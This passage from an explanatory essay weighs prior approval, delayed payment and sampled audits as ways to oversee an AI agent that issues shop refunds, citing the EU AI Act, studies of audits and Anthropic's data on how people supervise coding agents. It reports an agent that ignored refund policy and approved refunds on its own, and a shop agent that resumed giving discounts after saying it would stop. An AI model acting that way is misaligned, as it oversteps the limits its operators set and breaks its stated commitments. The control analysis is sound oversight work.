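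Article 14 of the EU's AI Act goes further on system design, requiring that high-risk AI systems be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. This includes understanding the system's limits, staying aware of automation bias, and being able to override or stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties don't apply yet. None of the three laws sets a minimum rate at which reviewers must catch errors.

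The AI Act's high-risk rules mostly don't cover ordinary refund decisions. Its list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring and access to essential public services, but not shop refunds. The rules might cover an agent that also decided whether customers could buy on credit.

Data protection law is less clear. Paying a customer 160 dollars hardly harms them, and refusing it will seldom affect them as seriously as losing a job or a loan. But under the European guidelines, a legal effect can include an effect on a person's contractual rights. In 2021 an Amsterdam court applied Article 22 to automatic deductions from a driver's earnings by the ride-hailing firm Ola, partly because they affected his rights under his contract. If an agent wrongly refused a refund, the customer could make a similar argument. The shop could answer that the refusal leaves the customer's legal right intact, and it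 isn't clear which side would win. Closing the account of a customer who claims too often is more likely to count as significant, especially if their business depends on the account.

Sign-off may do nothing to satisfy these laws, because the queue normally contains only refunds the agent proposes. The agent's refusals, which are more likely to harm customers, can go out without anyone reading them. Where the laws apply, the retailer would need a separate way for customers to reach a person who can review and reverse a refusal.

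## Auditing a sample afterwards instead of approving beforehand

A retailer can also let its agent pay refunds at once and check a sample of them later, in a post-hoc audit. The auditor compares each sampled case with the chat, the order and the payment record, and notes which refunds the retailer should have refused. The sample should also include some claims that the agent turned down.

An audit can't stop the refunds it examines, but it can show how often the agent makes mistakes. Because no customer is waiting, an auditor can spend ten minutes on a difficult file, or compare thirty files and find a pattern, such as nine complaints about the same courier.

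### Choosing which refunds to audit

In a random audit, every refund has the same chance of selection. If the retailer audits 5% of the 600 daily refunds above 50 dollars, it examines 30 a day, or 600 in 20 working days. If 12 of those are bad, the estimated share of bad refunds is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 3.5%.

An audit weighted by amount is more likely to select larger refunds. The 600 refunds total 90,000 dollars a day, so a sample of 30 takes about one refund for every 3,000 dollars paid. A 60-dollar refund has a 2% chance of selection, and a 900-dollar refund has a 30% chance. The share of bad refunds in this sample estimates the share of refund money that the firm wrongly paid, which may matter more to the firm than the share of all refunds that were bad.

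Retailers can also audit refunds flagged as unusual, such as a fourth claim from one customer or a sudden rise in claims for one product. This finds more bad refunds than random auditing for the same work. If 20% of flagged refunds are bad, auditing 30 of them a day finds 6 bad refunds on average, compared with 0.6 from 30 random audits. But the 20% doesn't measure the error rate among unflagged refunds, and a fault that produces ordinary-looking refunds can go unnoticed for months. The retailer could split its 30 audits into 20 random and 10 flagged ones, as long as it calculates the error rate from the random ones alone.

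### What a new fault costs before an audit finds it

Suppose a software update makes the agent misread the returns policy, which spoils a share p of refunds. The chance that a random sample of n refunds contains at least one spoiled refund is

1 − (1 − p)^n

and the sample needed for a 95% chance is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

A fault that makes 2% of refunds incorrect is likely to appear within about 150 audited cases. At 30 audits a day, that takes five days, during which the retailer pays 60 incorrect refunds worth about $9,000. A fault that affects 20% of refunds is likely to appear within 14 cases, or about half a day, but the retailer loses nearly as much in that time because incorrect refunds go out ten times as fast.

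The loss before detection therefore depends mainly on the share of refunds that the retailer audits.

| Share audited | Cost a day | Average loss before a spoiled refund is sampled | Loss before a 95% chance of sampling one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 12 dollars | 15,000 dollars | 45,000 dollars |
| 5% | 60 dollars | 3,000 dollars | 9,000 dollars |
| 20% | 240 dollars | 750 dollars | 2,100 dollars |

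The best share to audit depends on how often new faults appear. If one appears every T days, auditing a share s costs 1,200 × s dollars a day, and undetected faults cost an average of 150 / (s × T) dollars a day. The total is lowest when s is the square root of 1 / (8T). The best share is therefore 5% if a new fault appears about every 50 days, and 2.5% if one appears every 200 days.

These formulas assume that auditors recognise a spoiled refund when they see it, and that the firm can fix the fault immediately. If auditors recognise only half of the spoiled refunds, the sample needed to detect the 2% fault doubles to about 300, and the loss also doubles. Auditors of a random sample see a bad refund only once every day or two, so the low-prevalence effect probably applies to them too. The retailer should plant known bad cases in their sample to measure their catch rate, as it would for approvers.

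One bad refund also doesn't prove there is a new problem, because 2% of refunds were already bad. One or two cases may be enough to identify one if the auditor can see that the agent misapplied the policy. If the auditor can only count bad refunds, the retailer needs about 390 audits, or 13 days, for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 4%.

### Sign-off and audit at the retailer

The table compares sign-off on all 600 refunds with an audit of 5% of them. It leaves out wrong refusals and customers' waiting time, both of which would make sign-off look worse.

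| Dollars a day | Sign-off, 70% catch rate | Sign-off, 35% catch rate | Audit of 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost | 1,200 | 1,200 | 60 |
| Bad refunds stopped | 1,260 | 630 | 0 |
| Balance | +60 | −570 | −60 |

With careful approvers, sign-off is 120 dollars a day better than the audit. The audit matches it if its findings let the retailer prevent one bad refund in 15, for example by correcting how the agent applies one rule. With approvers who catch only 35% of bad refunds, the audit is 510 dollars a day better even if it prevents none, although the retailer would then do better still with neither control.

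Sign-off can also reveal faults. If the update causes 12 more wrong refunds a day and approvers stop 8 of them, someone reading their reasons for refusal could notice the pattern on the first day, well before a 5% audit probably would. This works only if the firm collects the reasons and approvers recognise the fault. If the approvers learned the returns policy from the same outdated guide as the agent, an auditor who checks against the current policy is more likely to find the fault.

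### Procurement officers in Punjab

Few experiments have tested what happens when an organisation removes prior approval. For *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (2021), Bandiera, Best and colleagues worked with the government of Punjab, Pakistan, and 600 procurement officers in 26 districts. These officers buy everyday supplies for public offices, and a separate accounting office normally has to approve the paperwork before the supplier gets paid.

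The researchers randomly divided the officers into four groups. One group got more autonomy, including cash they could spend without prior approval and a limit on the documents the accounting office could demand. A second group could earn bonuses for good value, a third got both, and the fourth carried on as before.

Autonomy alone reduced the prices that officers paid by 9%, without lowering quality. The effect was stronger where the approver tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year. Bonuses had little effect overall, but they reduced prices where the approver did not cause delays. The value of sign-off therefore depended on the approver. A slow approver cost the government more than the officers' extra freedom did, probably in part because suppliers charge more when they expect to wait for their money.

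The 9% figure doesn't apply to refunds, because no supplier raises refund prices in response to delay. The experiment also didn't compare approval with a new audit afterwards, so it supports removing some approvals more directly than replacing them with audits. It gives the retailer a reason to examine how the approval queue performs before attributing high costs to the agent. If one approver leaves claims until Friday, taking that approver's smaller cases out of the queue may be cheaper than looking for more bad requests in it.

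### Whether the threat of an audit deters people

Auditing a few cases can affect many others if people behave better when they know they might be checked. Since 2003, Brazil's federal government has audited municipalities chosen by public lottery. Teams of 10 to 15 auditors spend one or two weeks in each, examining accounts and inspecting public works.

In May 2009 the audit agency told a randomly chosen group of 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them a year later. This raised their annual risk of an audit to 25%, compared with about 5% elsewhere. Zamboni and Litschig (2018), in *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction*, found that the higher risk cut the share of audited procurement money involved in corruption by about 10 percentage points. The fall was mostly in purchases where officials had more freedom to choose the supplier. Corruption was already lower in open auctions, and the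 higher risk made no difference there.

The same threat had no measurable effect on local health services, although many patients reported closed clinics or absent doctors. Zamboni and Litschig suggest two reasons. Health workers risked at most their jobs, while procurement officials could face fines and prison. Auditors also found it hard to prove that a clinic had been closed on a given day, whereas the law required officials to document every step of a purchase. The study can't rule out that officials moved the corruption to money the federal auditors don't examine, or to a later year.

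*Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) used the same lotteries to compare municipalities facing their first audit with others that had been audited before. Corruption was about 8% lower in those with an earlier audit. In places with local media, it also fell by about 7.5% for each additional neighbouring municipality audited, which suggests that officials learn from what happens to others. In the paper's model, fear of legal consequences explains 72% of the overall reduction. Audits did not reduce mismanagement, such as irregular paperwork without signs of corruption.

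A lot of money can still go missing even when an audit is certain. An Indonesian experiment by the economist Benjamin Olken raised the chance that a village's road project would be audited from 4% to 100%. The share of spending that went missing fell by 8 percentage points from about 24%, so roughly two thirds of the loss remained.

Audits can also make people avoid whatever the auditors check most. Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz (2017), in *Distortion by Audit*, studied public purchasing in Chile, where auditors work through a checklist. An auction involves more steps than a direct contract, so auditors have more chances to find a mistake. According to *Can Audits Backfire?*, a summary of the research, this can discourage officials from using auctions, even though auction rules exist to protect public money. Similarly, if a retailer's audits count missing documents, staff could learn to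 prefer goodwill credits, which need no documents, to refunds, which need three.

Employees differ in how they respond to monitoring. In *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*, Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002) varied the monitoring of call-centre employees at a US telemarketing company. The 768 employees phoned potential donors for a nonprofit, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators*. A significant fraction cheated more when the company checked less, but many did not change their behaviour. Those who cheated more tended to see the employer as unfair or uncaring, according to Innovation Growth Lab's summary. Audits of approvers or customer service staff could therefore change behaviour most at firms whose staff feel badly treated.

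Random audits deter a dishonest customer much less than they deter a corrupt official. Someone who files a false claim for 160 dollars, with a 5% chance that the retailer checks it, comes out ahead on average unless the penalty exceeds 3,040 dollars. With a 25% chance, a penalty of 480 dollars is enough to remove the average gain. An account with a retailer is rarely worth 3,000 dollars to a customer. Repeated claims carry more risk, because even at the 5% rate, the chance that the retailer has audited at least one passes 50% after 14 claims.

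### Correcting an agent

An AI agent has no job or savings to lose, so an audit can't deter it through fear of punishment. Telling it that someone will check 5% of its refunds might still change how it writes, since language models respond to their instructions. Its mistakes mostly come from misunderstanding a rule or wrongly believing a customer, which makes them similar to the mismanagement that Brazilian audits failed to reduce.

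But a firm can correct an agent much more quickly than a workforce. If an audit finds that fifty employees refund opened software, the retailer has to retrain all fifty, and a few will forget. If an agent makes the same mistake, the retailer can change the refund function once, and every later refund follows the new rule. A single finding is therefore worth far more. If opened software accounts for one bad refund a day, the correction saves 150 dollars a day for as long as it lasts, more than twice the cost of the audits.

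Auditing afterwards prevents repeated mistakes only if the correction works. Changing the agent's instructions may not be enough. Anthropic's shop agent announced that it would stop offering discount codes, then resumed within days. A rule in code is more reliable when the software can check the facts the rule depends on, but some faults can't be fixed that way. If the agent concedes too much to customers who tell sad stories, for example, the firm can only adjust the instructions or switch models, then audit more cases to check whether the problem persists.

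### Whether the firm can get its money back

Paying first and checking later is safer when a firm can recover what it wrongly paid. It can cancel unspent store credit, and it can withhold a replacement that hasn't left the warehouse. Money refunded to a customer's card is much harder to get back. Suppose the retailer could recover 60% of one kind of concession after an audit. Each bad request would then cost it only 40% of the amount, and the break-even limit for sign-off would rise from 143 dollars to 357, provided the retailer checks those concessions later.

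If an audit finds that an agent granted a refund outside policy, the firm may also have no legal right to recover the money from a customer who told the truth. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, a legal commentary, argues that a customer can reasonably rely on a chatbot that carries the firm's brand and plays an official customer service role. A customer who lied has a weaker claim to keep the money, but suing for 160 dollars costs more than it recovers.

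The retailer doesn't have to recover small refunds paid by mistake, because it can accept an average loss of 3,000 dollars for each new fault in exchange for a cheaper control. A single mistaken refund of 40,000 dollars to a business customer would be too large a loss to accept, because it would cost more than a year and a half of daily audits.

### Errors that show up only later

Some errors are easier to see after payment. Three weeks after a refund, a reviewer can check whether the warehouse received the goods and whether the card company's records show that the customer was paid twice. Citigroup likewise found its mistaken credit of $81 trillion only afterwards, in the bank's balances.

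Other evidence disappears before the audit. The customer may throw the cracked grinder away, and has little reason to send another photo after getting the money. Some false claims can't be detected either before or after the refund. If a customer falsely says a parcel never arrived and the courier took no photo, neither an approver nor an auditor can tell that the customer is lying, and the auditor will count the refund as correct.

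Waiting for better evidence also delays the discovery of new faults. For a fault that costs $1,800 a day, a two-week wait before each audit adds about $25,000 to the loss. It is probably better to check most of the sample the next day and look again at a few cases once the return period has passed.

An audit afterwards works well for the agent's wrongful refusals, because the auditor can still pay the customer and apologise.

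### One mistake, thousands of refunds

A new employee who misunderstands the returns policy may get twenty refunds wrong before a colleague notices. An agent can make the same mistake in every chat at once, including at night and over a weekend when nobody audits. At 2,000 refunds a day, a fault that affects one in five leads to 800 incorrect refunds between Friday evening and Sunday evening.

In a widely repeated story from 2026, an AI customer service agent ignored the refund policy and approved refunds by itself. Digital Today attributes the story to Suja Viswesan, IBM's vice president of software cybersecurity. According to Future Humanism, a blog, the agent wrongly granted one refund, the customer left a good review, and the agent then granted more. Virtuwise's *The Quiet Catastrophe* traces the story to a report by Barbara Booth for the broadcaster CNBC. The three accounts share a source,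 so they amount to a single anecdote. It is also unclear how the agent could have learned from the review, since a language model doesn't normally change between chats unless the firm feeds reviews back into its memory, instructions or training.

Customers can also spread word of a fault. Suppose one person finds a false story that gets the agent to pay, and the number of people using it doubles every day. By the end of the sixth day, the retailer has paid 63 false claims, and a 5% audit has a 96% chance of having sampled at least one. If the retailer then needs three more days to understand the trick and fix the agent, the total reaches 511 claims, worth about 77,000 dollars, so the slow response costs far more than the small sample.

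An automatic ceiling can limit the losses. If the retailer normally pays 40 refunds a day of more than 50 dollars each for goods damaged in transit, it could stop automatic payment after 60 in a day and send the rest to an approver. With the spreading trick, the ceiling would take effect on the sixth day, after about 58 false claims worth 8,700 dollars in total. It would also delay refunds to some honest customers if a courier's van overturned and damaged many parcels, but that seems acceptable for most firms.

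### From approving each step to interrupting

People who use coding agents have begun to let them act without prior approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions do so in over 40%. In the longest-running sessions, the time the agent worked before stopping grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 within three months.

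Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, with interruptions rising from 5% of turns to about 9% (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), according to The Greek Courier's reprint of the study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Anthropic interprets this as a shift from reviewing each action to stepping in when needed. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* plays down the increase, stating in a heading that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

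The rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% doesn't show that experienced users supervise better. Someone who approves every action can stop a mistake by refusing it, but once they give up approvals, they can only stop the agent by interrupting. Experienced users may also set harder tasks that go wrong more often. And because Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time of the study, part of the shift may come from people changing a setting they never liked. The figures also don't show how many mistakes either group let through.

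Interrupting an agent works better for a coding task that runs for forty minutes than for a refund, which takes one step. By the time a supervisor at the retailer sees a bad refund on a screen, the money has gone, so the retailer would have to delay payment to make a single refund interruptible. The supervisor can still interrupt a pattern of refunds. If claims for one brand of grinder triple by eleven in the morning, a supervisor whose display shows the increase can turn off automatic refunds for that brand while someone reads a few chats.

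### Combining approval, delay and audits

A firm can require sign-off for large payments that it can't recover, delay medium ones and audit the rest. A delayed payment goes out automatically after a set time, such as a day, unless someone stops it. During the delay, software can check the claim against warehouse scans and card records, and an approver can review any claim it flags. The agent should tell the customer that the refund is pending, because a refund is harder to stop once the customer has been promised it.

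Fortune (2026) describes a proposal that applies a similar idea to agents that work for a fee. The fee stays in escrow, an account that neither side controls, until someone has verified the work. If the agent must use a customer's money before anyone can verify the result, an underwriter can charge a premium and cover the losses. A retailer's own delay is simpler, but like escrow, it helps only if evidence arrives while the money is being held.

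Suppose 50 of the retailer's daily refunds exceed 400 dollars, with an average of 500 dollars. Another 150 are between 143 and 400 dollars, with an average of 220 dollars. The software flags 30 of the 150 smaller refunds, including half of the bad ones. Approvers catch 70% of the bad requests they review.

| Size of refund | Number a day | Control | Cost | Bad refunds stopped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
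| Above 400 dollars | 50 | Sign-off | 100 dollars | 350 dollars |
| 143 to 400 dollars | 150 | One-day delay, 30 reviewed | 60 dollars | 231 dollars |
| 50 to 143 dollars | 400 | Paid at once, 5% audited | 40 dollars | 0 |
| Under 50 dollars | 1,400 | Paid at once, 1% audited | 28 dollars | 0 |

This scheme gains 353 dollars a day with 114 reviews and audits, which take less than eight hours. Sign-off on the 200 largest refunds gains 412 dollars a day but leaves the other 1,800 refunds unexamined. The audits make up the 59-dollar difference if they help the retailer prevent one bad 80-dollar refund a day.

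The delay is the least certain part. Delaying the 150 medium refunds and reviewing 30 of them gains 171 dollars a day, compared with 162 for reviewing all 150 before payment. A few extra messages from impatient customers would cancel out that difference. The delay is clearly worthwhile only if the software flags well over half of the bad requests. For a claim like the grinder's, where the shop doesn't ask for the goods back, waiting a day may bring no new evidence.

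The order of the layers also matters. In Claude Code's automatic mode, Anthropic applies a user's permission rules before its automated check, but ignores permissions so broad that commands would skip the check entirely. The retailer should likewise make sure a standing permission, such as "always refund members", can't bypass the ceiling or the sign-off on large amounts.

Audit results can then justify a higher limit. Suppose the retailer audits 300 refunds of one kind and finds no bad ones. It can then be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of refunds of that kind are bad. The break-even amount at 1% is 286 dollars, so the retailer could raise the limit for that kind from 143 dollars to 286. If it finds one bad refund, the share could be as high as 1.6%, which supports a limit of about 181 dollars. If it finds two, the share could be as high as 2.1%, and the limit should stay at 143 dollars.

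Refunds just above the old limit may be wrong more often than those below it, particularly once customers learn that the limit has moved. The retailer should therefore raise it in steps and audit more of the newly exempt refunds at first. Earlier audits are also weak evidence about an agent that runs on a new model. After each change of model, the retailer could audit 20% of refunds for a week, which would cost an extra 180 dollars a day, and bring back the old limit if the error rate has risen.
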